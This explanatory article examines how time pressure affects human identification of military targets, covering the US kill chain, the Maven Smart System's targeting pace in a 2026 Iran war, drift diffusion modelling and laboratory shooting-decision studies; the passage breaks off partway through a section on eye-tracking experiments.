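# Human Judgement of Target Identity When Military Decision Time Is Short

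## What is a targeting loop, and how little time does it leave?

Target identification is the judgement that a particular person, vehicle, building or aircraft is something a military force may attack. Misidentification means mistaking a civilian or a friendly unit for the enemy, or the enemy for someone harmless. Identification is usually one step in a targeting loop, the repeated cycle of finding, identifying, deciding, attacking and reassessing. The cycle also includes choosing a weapon and obtaining permission, and each attack informs the choice of the next.

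A targeting loop can take days or minutes. Staff officers may spend days planning a strike on a bridge or a headquarters before any aircraft takes off. A warship's crew may have a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is a fighter or an airliner. Since the United States began fielding software that proposes targets faster than earlier staffs could assemble them, officers far from the fighting can also run short of time.

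### One target, six steps

US forces divide the work on a target that turns up during an operation into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call this sequence the kill chain. The standard account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US services. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* adds detail on who does what in an air operations centre, the headquarters that runs an air campaign. In an invented example, the sequence begins when a drone's camera picks up a long truck leaving a barn, in a district where analysts expect the enemy to hide missile launchers.

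The drone was over that district because planners sent it there. The U.S. Air Force wants commanders to anticipate what a sensor will find rather than request unfocused detection. This saves hours of empty video, but it also means that somebody expected a launcher before anybody saw a truck. At the find step, the staff classify the detection as a potential target, not a target, or unknown. If it is not a target, they drop it or add it to the no-strike list of protected sites. They are allowed to classify it as unknown, but then they have to keep looking.

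At the fix step, analysts turn more sensors on the truck to identify it and locate it exactly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place positive identification at this step. The staff also estimate how long the truck will stay within reach, so the truck's identity and the deadline for acting on it are judged at the same stage. Then someone has to track the truck. If the watchers lose it in a tunnel, they go back to the fix step, and possibly to the find step, since the truck that comes out may be a different one.

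The decision whether to strike comes in the target step. Operations staff check the truck against the commander's aims, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how troops may use force). They estimate the harm to bystanders, pick a weapon, and get approval from whoever holds the authority. That may be the air commander, an officer acting for the commander or, for certain sensitive targets, someone above the commander of the whole joint force. This can be the longest of the six steps because it involves so many requirements. In the engage step, the order goes to a crew, and someone confirms again that the target is hostile. In the assess step, staff use sensors to examine the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

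On paper, analysts establish the target's identity at fix, the operations staff review its status during validation, and the crew or their controller confirm its identity at engage. In practice, these three checks can become one. When the aircraft that finds the truck also carries the missile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect find and fix to happen almost at once and the approval process to be shorter. A single aircraft can sometimes carry out the whole sequence, so the person who first judged the truck to be a launcher may also be the one who confirms it.

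US forces usually define positive identification as reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target. They attach no percentage to the phrase, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) leaves each combatant command, such as the one for the Middle East, to set its own procedures for reaching that certainty. The usual means are eyesight, electronic emissions, transponders that answer a coded query, and techniques that recognise an aircraft without its cooperation. All of these are better at identifying an object's physical type than at establishing anything else, such as whether a building still houses soldiers or what someone intends. The US Air Force distinguishes three levels of combat identification: whether the thing is friend, foe or neutral; what type of platform it is; and what its operators intend, which is the only level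 it qualifies with "when possible".

### Boyd's loop

The six steps list an organisation's tasks. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned strategist, sketched a more general scheme, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in his briefing *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. The six steps fit this loop fairly well. Finding and tracking are observation, the target step is decision, engagement is action, and assessment begins observation again. Fixing an identity belongs mostly to orientation, Boyd's word for making sense of what one sees using what one already knows.

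Boyd's sketch also has two lines that the six steps lack. Both start at orientation and bypass decision, one going back to observation and the other straight to action, and Boyd labelled both "implicit guidance and control". A crew's existing picture of events steers what they look at, and practised people may act on that picture without separately deciding to. If Boyd was right, a crew can follow a procedure that includes a decision step without anyone making a decision at that step.

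Officers tend to invoke the loop to explain the value of speed, because the side that completes it faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the 2026 war, praising AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". An expert who described the loop to Fortune (2026) said AI plays a role in observation, in tactical decisions and in action, where drones fly on alone when jamming cuts their link. The expert did not list orientation, but included the interpretation of satellite and electronic data under observation, and it is by interpreting such data that people or machines settle a target's identity.

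### Planned, sudden and self-defence engagements

Deliberate targeting means attacking a target that staff chose and reviewed before the operation. In an air campaign, they do this through the air tasking order, a schedule that usually covers 24 hours of flying and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Dynamic targeting means attacking a target that someone found, or whose status changed, too late for the schedule. The work may then have to be finished in minutes. The U.S. Air Force says the steps in the two processes differ only in timing. It also warns against equating deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with moving ones, since a building can become a dynamic target when a person being sought enters it.

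According to the same manual, the shorter timetable means less coordination, less thought about fuses and angles of attack, less protection for crews, and a higher risk of hitting friendly forces or bystanders. Commanders may accept more of that risk when the threat is grave. Planned targets also go through the six steps, but mostly to confirm earlier decisions, and that confirmation is only as reliable as the target's file. According to Klare, the most likely explanation so far for the US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab is an outdated file that still counted the school as part of a military base.

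Self-defence engagements differ from both because a unit that comes under attack, or sees signs of an imminent one, may respond without a target list or a staff review. The person under threat or the local commander decides. That person has to judge intent, which is the level of identification with the weakest evidence, and usually has the least time to do it.

### Where the time pressure comes from

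When a threat is approaching, defenders must decide what to do before it arrives. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* fired on Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after the airliner left the runway at Bandar Abbas. The attack killed 290 people, a toll that O'Connor (2026) compares with Minab's in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The crew had less than seven minutes to decide, because they first had to notice the aircraft and pass reports to one another. Defenders in such a case may die if they delay, or may believe at the time that they will.

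Delaying an attack on a fleeting target can mean losing the chance to hit it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, gives an example in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, US analysts spotted what they took for a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. Those 18 minutes included the handover, the Ukrainian decision and the attack itself, so only an unknown part of them was available for a second opinion on the target's identity. A crew in this position can at least keep watching if they can keep track of the target and a launch would not be catastrophic.

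The remaining source of pressure is the tempo the organisation has chosen. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Many of those targets were presumably not about to move. The pace does have a military justification, since an enemy under continuous attack has no chance to repair radars or move missiles. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, thinks leaders have taken this reasoning too far. He told O'Connor that they had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming aircraft, a commander can relax this deadline by ordering fewer strikes or assigning more reviewers.

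### What the Maven Smart System does

The software behind the Iran figures is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that gathers data and suggests targets or actions but leaves approval to a person. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. The data company Palantir builds the platform, which had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that it had more than 100,000 by September 2026.

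The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target, and human analysts check the label. The user then picks a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, let users question the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven is used in all six steps of the targeting loop.

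Most of the time saved comes from clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that takes over the 97 per cent could give people far longer to think about each target, or the same few minutes for each of many more targets, depending on the people who set the workload. CSIS holds that Maven can speed decisions up "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers only speed and headcount. Manson's reporting points the other way. She told GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

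### Throughput is not decision time

O'Connor gives 13,000 targets "by the one-month mark", but the White House count that Klare cites, more than 13,000 in 38 days, agrees better with the 11,000 that the administration had announced by about day 32. Both official figures give an average of about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the opening day's rate. CSIS calls the opening day's rate a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven.

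In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026) later described this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the original comparison is of staff numbers and does not support that claim. Probasco also reported that army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to leave a target alone.

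| What was counted | Rate | Average interval across the whole force |
|---|---|---|
| Army goal for decisions, 2024 (Probasco) | 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds |
| Targets Maven could process with language models (GZERO Media) | 5,000 a day | 17 seconds |
| Targets struck in Iran, first 24 hours (CSIS) | over 1,000 a day | 86 seconds |
| Targets struck in Iran, 38-day average (Klare) | about 340 a day | about 4 minutes |

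The right-hand column shows the gap between one item and the next for an entire military, in which many people work side by side, not the time one person had to think. The time a reviewer has depends on staffing. If *R* reviewers each work *H* hours a day on *N* targets, and each target needs *k* separate looks, the average time per look is *RH*/(*Nk*). The staffing numbers in the following examples are invented. If 20 reviewers work 12 hours each and share 1,000 targets, with one look per target, they have 240 hours in total, or about 14 minutes per target. That is about ten times the 86-second interval. If each target needs three looks, the average falls to just under five minutes per look. With only five reviewers and one look per target, it is 3.6 minutes.

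The formula also assumes that staff review each target on the day it is struck, but they can review planned targets earlier. Staff could have examined the targets of 28 February weeks before, for an hour or ten seconds each, and the number of strikes that day would have been the same.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview replayed by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. For Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, his figures mean that preparation time per target fell from at least nine working days to about five minutes, if the one person worked 12 hours a day. But Sankar's company sells the product, and he did not explain what the work included or who checked it afterwards.

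Measured review times are mostly unpublished. Feldstein described the windows to O'Connor as "exceedingly small" but gave no number. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the government will not disclose even what the main systems do. The best-known figure, 20 seconds per target in Israel's Gaza campaign, is disputed, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

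## Why do hurried decisions rely more on expectation?

A person who has to identify a target quickly collects less evidence than one who can wait, but both may start with the same beliefs about what the target is likely to be. Those beliefs affect the hurried judgement more because there is less evidence to counter them. Psychologists study this with the drift diffusion model, a mathematical description of how people choose between two answers when the evidence is noisy. The same few quantities in the model determine both how often someone is wrong and how long they take to answer, so researchers can calculate how many more errors a shorter deadline should cause.

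### Collecting evidence until there is enough

Suppose a drone operator is watching a man on a screen and has to call him hostile or not hostile. In the model, the operator keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at *x*₀, which is zero for an operator with no leaning and above zero for one who expects an enemy. It then rises at an average rate *v*, the drift, if the man is a combatant, and falls at the same average rate if he is a civilian. Noise of size *s* also moves the total up and down, because a shadow can briefly look like a rifle barrel and attention wanders. The operator says "hostile" when the total reaches +*a* and "not hostile" when it reaches −*a*.

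The distance *a* is the decision threshold, the amount of evidence a person requires before answering. The drift, *v*, depends largely on the scene and is larger when the view of the man's hands is sharp than when it is blurred. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models for behaviour in traffic, also separates the evidence from the person's caution and leanings, which can change the answer even when the evidence stays the same.

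The operator makes a mistake when noise carries the total to the wrong threshold. This happens less often when the thresholds are far away, but the total then takes longer to reach either of them. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give exact formulas for both effects. For an operator who starts at zero, they come down to:

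error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. Setting *v* and *s* to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple and leaves time in arbitrary units. An operator with a threshold of 1.5 then takes 1.36 units on average and is wrong 4.7 per cent of the time. Halving the threshold to 0.75 cuts the mean time by about two-thirds, to 0.48 units, but nearly quadruples the error rate, to 18.2 per cent.

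The threshold also determines how confident an operator is when deciding. If combatants and civilians are equally common, the patient operator decides at about 95 per cent certainty and the hurried one at about 82 per cent. The US standard of "reasonable certainty" does not specify whether 82 per cent is enough.

Poor images can cause as many errors as haste, but the decisions take longer. If the picture deteriorates until *v* is only 0.5, an operator who keeps the threshold at 1.5 also makes 18.2 per cent errors and takes 1.9 units over each decision, four times as long as the hurried operator with the good picture. An investigator could not tell haste from bad imagery using the error rates alone, but could with the decision times as well, at least in this simple case.

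### Why a lower threshold can look efficient

People who lower their thresholds under pressure are not necessarily careless. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) measures success by the reward rate, which is the share of correct decisions divided by the average time per decision, including the pause before the next one. Raising the threshold improves accuracy but slows decisions, so the reward rate usually peaks at an intermediate threshold.

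With a pause of one unit between decisions, the hurried operator in the example makes 0.55 correct decisions per unit of time and the patient one 0.40. But the hurried operator also makes about six times as many wrong decisions per unit of time, and this measure, the reward rate, counts each of them only as lost time. That may be suitable for experiments in which animals work for juice, but it is a poor way to score decisions about whom to kill. The US Army's goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour has the same weakness if nobody counts the bad ones separately. The hurried operator's advantage also depends on the workload. With a pause of ten units, the patient operator makes slightly more correct decisions per unit of time.

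### Starting closer to "hostile"

Suppose a briefing has led the operator to expect an enemy, so the total starts at 0.3 instead of zero. At the high threshold, the operator still needs 1.2 units of evidence to say "hostile", and the expectation has supplied a fifth of the required total. At the low threshold, the operator needs only 0.45 more, and the expectation has supplied two-fifths. The same expectation therefore makes up twice as large a share of what the hurried operator requires.

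For a civilian, the chance of being judged hostile is now:

(exp(2*vx*₀/*s*²) − exp(−2*va*/*s*²)) / (exp(2*va*/*s*²) − exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

This gives 8.8 per cent at the high threshold and 37.5 per cent at the low one. In both cases, the expectation roughly doubles a civilian's risk of being judged hostile. But the hurried operator's risk was already high, so the expectation adds about 19 mistaken "hostile" judgements per 100 civilians, compared with about four when the operator is patient.

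The expectation does help with real combatants, as the hurried operator now misses 7.6 per cent of them instead of 18.2 and takes 0.34 units on average to judge one instead of 0.48. With these values, a starting point of 0.3 is right for an operator who believes that about 65 per cent of the people on the screen are combatants. If that belief is true, the overall error rate stays at 18.2 per cent while the mean decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.39 units. An accurate expectation therefore saves time without reducing overall accuracy, but the operator misses fewer combatants and mistakes more civilians for combatants.

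A starting point may reflect fear of missing an enemy rather than an expectation of meeting one. Starting at 0.3 is mathematically the same as starting at zero and requiring less evidence to say "hostile" than to say "not hostile". A sentry who thinks an attack is unlikely, but would die if he missed one, could have the same starting point as a sentry who thinks an attack is probable. To tell these explanations apart, researchers using the model also need to know what each person believed and stood to lose.

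### When most of the people watched are civilians

The damage from errors depends on the base rate, the share of people observed who are lawful targets. Suppose 10 of the 100 people an operator watches are combatants, and the operator starts at zero. At the high threshold, the operator judges an average of 9.5 combatants and 4.3 civilians to be hostile, so 69 per cent of the "hostile" judgements are right. At the low threshold, the operator judges an average of 8.2 combatants and 16.4 civilians to be hostile, so only 33 per cent are right.

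The hurried operator is still correct about 82 per cent of the people on the screen, but two-thirds of those marked as hostile are civilians, because civilians outnumber combatants nine to one. A commander who heard the 82 per cent figure might assume that it was the share of people marked as hostile who were combatants. If the operator also starts at 0.3, the share of "hostile" judgements that are right drops from a third to 21 per cent.

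| With *v* = *s* = 1 | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean decision time, neutral start | 1.36 | 0.48 |
| Civilians judged hostile, neutral start | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Civilians judged hostile, start at 0.3 | 8.8% | 37.5% |
| Combatants judged not hostile, start at 0.3 | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| "Hostile" judgements that are right, 10% combatants, neutral start | 69% | 33% |
| "Hostile" judgements that are right, 10% combatants, start at 0.3 | 55% | 21% |

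Telling the operator the true base rate would not by itself solve the problem. An operator who knew that only one person in ten was a combatant, and who required only 82 per cent certainty, could call everybody "not hostile" without looking at the screen. That would be correct 90 per cent of the time but miss every combatant. Few commanders would accept this, so somebody has to decide how many missed combatants are worth one civilian wrongly attacked, which cannot be worked out from the formulas.

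### Students deciding whether to shoot

A laboratory task that psychologists built to study police shootings resembles a targeting decision. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, fitted the drift diffusion model to results from four studies that used this task. The participants were white undergraduates (56, 116, 38 and 108 in the four studies). They watched neighbourhood scenes on a screen until a man appeared holding either a handgun or a harmless object, such as a phone or a wallet, and had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Half the men were Black and half were white.

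The students had 850 milliseconds to answer in Study 1, 750 in Study 3, and 630 in Studies 2 and 4. They lost points for late answers. They also lost 40 points for failing to shoot an armed man but only 20 for shooting an unarmed one, because the designers wanted the penalties to reflect the stakes for a police officer.

The estimated gap between the two thresholds (2*a* in the notation above) narrowed as the deadline shortened, as the psychologists had predicted. It was 1.36 at 850 milliseconds, 1.10 at 750, and 1.04 and 0.99 in the two studies with the shortest deadline. Students also made more errors when they had less time. They got roughly 11 per cent of their answers wrong at 750 milliseconds, even though the experimenters had blurred the object on half the trials, and about 26 per cent wrong at 630.

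These comparisons are between different groups of students, so something other than the deadline may account for part of the change. In *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood (2023) manipulated speed directly and also found that people under time pressure required less evidence. They found no change in the drift or the starting point. Pleskac and his co-authors estimated weaker drift at the shorter deadlines, which suggests that the hurried students also took in poorer evidence from each moment of looking. The two teams agree about the threshold but disagree about whether haste also harms perception. Experiments with stress and attention also bear on that question.

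The students started closer to "shoot" in all four studies, as the points scheme encouraged, but no closer for Black men than for white men. Race affected the drift instead. When the psychologists combined the studies, students drifted towards "shoot" faster when a Black man held a gun than when a white man did. The estimated difference was 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.39, which only just excludes zero. The estimate for harmless objects was in the same direction, but its interval included zero. The students also set slightly higher thresholds for Black men, perhaps to guard against their own prejudice.

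This kind of bias can appear in errors or in response times, depending on the deadline. With 850 milliseconds, the students were quicker to shoot armed Black men and slower to hold fire on unarmed ones, yet they wrongly shot fewer unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. In Study 4, with 630 milliseconds, the bias appeared in the errors, as students shot 31 per cent of unarmed Black men and 28 per cent of unarmed white men. Earlier researchers had also found that the bias tends to move from errors to response times when people have longer to answer. But the signal detection models they usually fitted used only which button people pressed, so these models could miss the bias at longer deadlines.

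Shorter deadlines went with more errors of both kinds, shooting unarmed men and failing to shoot armed ones, but blurring the object in Study 3 made students less inclined to shoot. They failed to shoot 13 per cent of the men with blurred guns, against 9 per cent when the gun was clear, and they shot 10 per cent of the men holding blurred harmless objects, against 12 per cent when the object was clear. In the model, this happens because a blurred gun provides weaker evidence.

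The exact estimates deserve some caution. Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, reanalysed Studies 1 and 2, in which students missed the deadline on 3 and 10 per cent of trials. They reproduced the original estimates when they included the number of missed deadlines, but got wider thresholds and weaker drift when they left it out. The two analyses should have agreed if a simple diffusion process had produced the students' answers, so Henrich and Klauer concluded that the model does not fully fit. The finding that hurried students made more errors does not depend on how well the model fits.

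### When a warning changes what people see

The worked example assumes that an expectation changes only the starting point. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, tested whether a warning works that way. Before each picture of a man, they gave 102 students and 51 police officers a message like what a dispatcher tells an officer. On half the trials the message said that the man was armed, and he was armed in three out of four of those trials. When the message mentioned no weapon, he was armed in one out of four.

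Participants wrongly shot 20.2 per cent of unarmed men after a false warning, and 14.7 per cent when the message had not mentioned a weapon. They failed to shoot 22.0 per cent of armed men when they had received no warning, and 15.9 per cent when they had. Both results fit the idea that people rely on what they expect. But after a warning, the starting point moved clearly towards "don't shoot" rather than "shoot", which surprised the psychologists. The warning instead weakened the drift towards "don't shoot" that a harmless object produced.

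Johnson and his colleagues wondered whether they were measuring the starting point properly, so they ran a second study with 102 students and varied the scoring instead of the warnings. The starting point moved as expected, and students shot 38.7 per cent of unarmed men when the scoring rewarded shooting, against 20.6 per cent when it discouraged shooting. The measure therefore seems to work, which makes the odd result from the warnings harder to dismiss. The psychologists suggest that a warning may lead people to look for confirmation of it rather than search openly. This would be a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes.

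How much waiting corrects an expectation depends on whether the expectation shifts the operator's starting point or changes how the operator weighs evidence. An operator who starts at 0.3 but weighs the evidence fairly will misjudge 37.5 per cent of civilians as hostile at the low threshold and 8.8 per cent at the high one. If the operator starts at zero, but a warning halves the weight of everything that suggests a civilian, so that *v* is 0.5 for civilians, the figures are 32.1 and 18.2 per cent. Waiting for the high threshold removes most of the errors in the first case but less than half in the second.

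For trained people in longer encounters, expectation probably affects both their initial inclination to shoot and how they build up evidence. The same team later put 659 Milwaukee police officers through video scenes with realistic handguns (*Modeling police officers’ deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*). The type of scene and the suspect's behaviour shifted the officers' initial inclination to shoot, which the warnings had not done. Race again affected how evidence built up once the object came into view. Officers were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects had not behaved antagonistically.

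### When more time does not help

All these experiments differ from a targeting decision. The students were never in danger and only had to judge whether the object was a gun. Pleskac and his colleagues point out that a police officer has to judge the whole threat, and that real encounters may offer no explicit "don't shoot" choice. An air-defence crew also has minutes to decide, while the students had less than a second, and its evidence arrives as scattered reports, some of them copied from one another. Applying the model to such a crew is therefore an analogy. The effect of the starting point is most likely to carry over, since any rule that stops collecting evidence sooner gives a prior belief more influence.

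Even in the model, a longer look improves accuracy only if the scene contains information. If nothing on the screen distinguishes a combatant from a civilian, *v* is zero. For that case, Srivastava and colleagues give an error rate of 50 per cent from a neutral start, whatever the threshold. Doubling the threshold from 0.75 to 1.5 makes the decision take four times as long without improving accuracy. An operator who starts at 0.3 would call 70 per cent of such people hostile at the low threshold and 60 per cent at the high one, based only on the briefing and chance. Hours of drone surveillance can leave an operator in this position if the camera never shows anything that indicates whether a person is a combatant.

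The operator also has to read the information fairly. Pleskac and colleagues warn that telling people to slow down and collect more evidence should reduce errors but will not remove a bias in the evidence itself. If that bias is strong enough, collecting more evidence increases errors. Suppose an operator has come to see ordinary conduct, such as digging by a road or running from an aircraft, as slightly more typical of fighters than of farmers. A civilian's behaviour then moves the total slowly towards "hostile", at a rate of, say, 0.2. Starting from zero, the operator wrongly judges 57 per cent of such civilians hostile at the low threshold and 65 per cent at the high one, and is more confident at the high one.

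## What do stress and haste do to perception in experiments?

The psychologists who fitted the drift diffusion model to hurried shooting decisions agreed that people with less time settle for less evidence, but disagreed about whether they also see less well. Experiments on stress should help answer this, but "stress" can mean a deadline for answering, fear of being hurt, or mental load, which is how much a person has to keep track of at once, such as two radio channels and a map. The crew of a warship with an aircraft closing on it has all three. A drone crew on another continent may have a deadline and a heavy load but no reason to fear for its own safety, so findings about frightened people may not apply to it.

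### Measuring what people can tell apart

Someone who shoots a man holding a phone may have seen a gun. Or the shooter may have seen a phone, or nothing definite, and fired anyway. To separate these cases, researchers usually start from the hit rate (the share of armed men shot) and the false-alarm rate (the share of unarmed men shot), and work out two measures:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

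criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d′* of zero is no better than guessing, and a *d′* of 3 is close to perfect. A negative *c* means the person leans towards shooting.

Suppose a soldier shoots 84 per cent of enemies and 16 per cent of friends, which gives a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of zero. If fear raises those figures to 93 and 31 per cent, *d′* is still 2 but *c* falls to −0.5. The soldier can tell friend from enemy as well as before but is readier to fire. If fear instead changed the figures to 69 and 31 per cent, *c* would stay at zero and *d′* would fall to 1.

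Researchers calculate *d′* from the buttons people press, so it can fall even when people see correctly but press the wrong button.

### Errors people know they have made

The shooting task that Pleskac and his co-authors modelled comes from *The Police Officer's Dilemma* by Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), who varied the deadline but not fear or load. Over 80 trials, forty students with 850 milliseconds to answer failed to shoot an average of 1.1 armed men and shot 2.7 unarmed men. In a second study with a shorter window, the averages were 3.9 and 5.7. Calculated from these averages, *d′* fell from about 3.4 to 2.4, so the students with less time were worse at telling armed men from unarmed men, but *c* only moved from −0.2 to −0.1, so they were no readier to shoot.

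B. Keith Payne, one of the first psychologists to study such errors, had devised a simpler task in 2001. A Black or white face flashes up, then a gun or a hand tool, and the participant says which object it was. People were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after a Black face, and this bias shrank steadily as they took longer to answer. Payne at first called the error "misperceiving a weapon", and other psychologists used similar language.

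Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005), in *Mental control and visual illusions*, tested whether people really were misperceiving. They showed 33 students each tool or gun for a tenth of a second, covered it with a pattern of dots, and required an answer within half a second. The students then rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 6, with no time limit. They got 10 per cent of the tools and 7 per cent of the guns wrong, and nearly always knew when they had made a mistake. A statistical model could correctly sort 97 per cent of the answers into right and wrong using only the confidence ratings.

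In a second experiment, another 33 students answered under the same deadline and then saw the question "Actually gun or tool?", with no time limit. They corrected almost all their mistakes, and the racial pattern disappeared. On a scale where 1 means telling guns from tools perfectly, they scored 0.77 on the hurried answer and 0.97 on the unhurried one. The object had vanished before the first answer, so the extra time did not give them a longer look at it. They had apparently recognised a tool but pressed "gun" anyway, much as people shown the word "red" in blue ink sometimes say "red" when asked for the colour of the ink.

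Payne and colleagues could not rule out an illusion that lasted a few hundred milliseconds and then cleared. They used sharp photographs of only four guns and four tools, which the students saw repeatedly. They expected people with a poor view to misread the object itself, and they thought that many real police confrontations combine a poor view with a deadline. Even so, their result weakens one side of the earlier disagreement. Pleskac and his co-authors also relied on button presses when they estimated weaker drift at short deadlines, so part of what looked like poorer evidence may have been poorer control of the response.

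### Fear of a shock

Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, tried to vary fear. They tested 22 civilians in one study and 54 police recruits in another, all in a brain scanner. Participants saw one of two opponents on a screen. A mistake with one opponent led to an electric shock, and a mistake with the other led only to a message. After a wait of unpredictable length, the opponent drew a gun or a phone. Participants had to press a button to shoot if it was a gun and do nothing if it was a phone.

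Under threat of shock, both the recruits and the civilians shot armed opponents faster and missed fewer of them. The recruits also shot more of the opponents who had drawn a phone. Hashemi and colleagues detected no such increase among the civilians, but this is weak evidence that civilians were immune, because the study included only 22 of them and did not compare the two groups directly.

The recruits shot more of both the armed and the unarmed, so they had probably become readier to shoot. However, the experiment did not completely isolate the effect of fear. Participants also received a shock for answering too slowly, and this penalty was more painful when they faced the frightening opponent. The harsher penalty may explain some of the extra speed, and perhaps some of the wrongful shots.

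Before anything had been drawn, the threat also slowed the recruits' hearts and, when they repeated the task standing on a balance platform, made them sway less. This response, called freezing, seems to have prepared them to act, although people often take it for helplessness. Recruits who froze more also tended to speed up more under threat, and in both studies people with more activity in a midbrain region linked to freezing were quicker to shoot correctly. Freezing was not clearly related to whether they shot the wrong person.

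### Soldiers and unclear camouflage

A later study used a task closer to military identification. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, tested 79 male US soldiers in a virtual-reality room. An animated soldier walked towards the participant in friendly or enemy camouflage, which the participant had memorised beforehand, and the participant had to shoot him or let him pass. To vary fear, the researchers had each man do the task on two days, wearing a belt around his torso that gave him a shock for each error on one day and only vibrated on the other. They also blended the two camouflage patterns to make some figures hard to identify. They set no deadline other than the figure's approach.

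The threat of shock did not reliably change how well the soldiers told friend from enemy. Their average *d′* was 1.4 with the shock belt and 1.1 with the vibrating one, a difference in the unexpected direction that just missed statistical significance. The threat did not shift their criterion either. It did make them fire when the enemy was about 5 per cent farther away, and their confidence dropped from 3.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale.

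Without the threat, the soldiers let enemies in unclear camouflage come closer before firing than enemies in clear camouflage. With the threat, they did not give the unclear cases this extra time. The finding comes only from correct shots and is statistically borderline. If it holds up, it matters more for targeting than the average speed does, because waiting is most likely to help in unclear cases.

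The clarity of the camouflage had a much larger effect on errors. In the table, a clear pattern is purely friendly or purely enemy, and an unclear one is a 65/35 mix of the two.

| | Enemies shot | Friends shot |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of shock, clear pattern | 82% | 12% |
| Threat of shock, unclear pattern | 77% | 27% |
| Vibration only, clear pattern | 64% | 11% |
| Vibration only, unclear pattern | 81% | 29% |

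Unclear patterns lowered the soldiers' sensitivity and made them readier to shoot, so they shot more than twice as many friends. In Pleskac's third study, however, blurring the object made students slightly less willing to shoot. Perhaps students who could not make out a gun tended to assume there was none, while the soldiers always faced an armed man walking towards them, whatever he was wearing. The two results at least show that poor images can make people either more or less willing to shoot.

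Soldiers without the threat shot only 64 per cent of enemies in clear camouflage, which is hard to explain. Each man saw 15 figures a day, spread over several levels of clarity, so his shooting rate for any one kind of figure depended on a few decisions.

The bigger weakness is that the soldiers were not very frightened. Their hearts beat faster under threat (90 beats a minute against 83, in the 52 men with usable recordings), but they did not report more anxiety, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise. Cantelon and colleagues point out that earlier shock experiments had found more shots at friendly targets. The study is decent evidence that mild fear can hurry people without making them worse at telling friend from enemy, but it is poor evidence about how people judge targets when they think they might die.

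### What frightened officers look at

Stronger fear produced more wrongful shots in a 2012 experiment by Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans in the Netherlands. They put 36 police officers through video scenes, and in some scenes a small cannon fired plastic pellets at the officers. The officers wore eye trackers so that the experimenters could check whether fear changed where the officers looked. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026), a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, bases much of its account of stress on this experiment.

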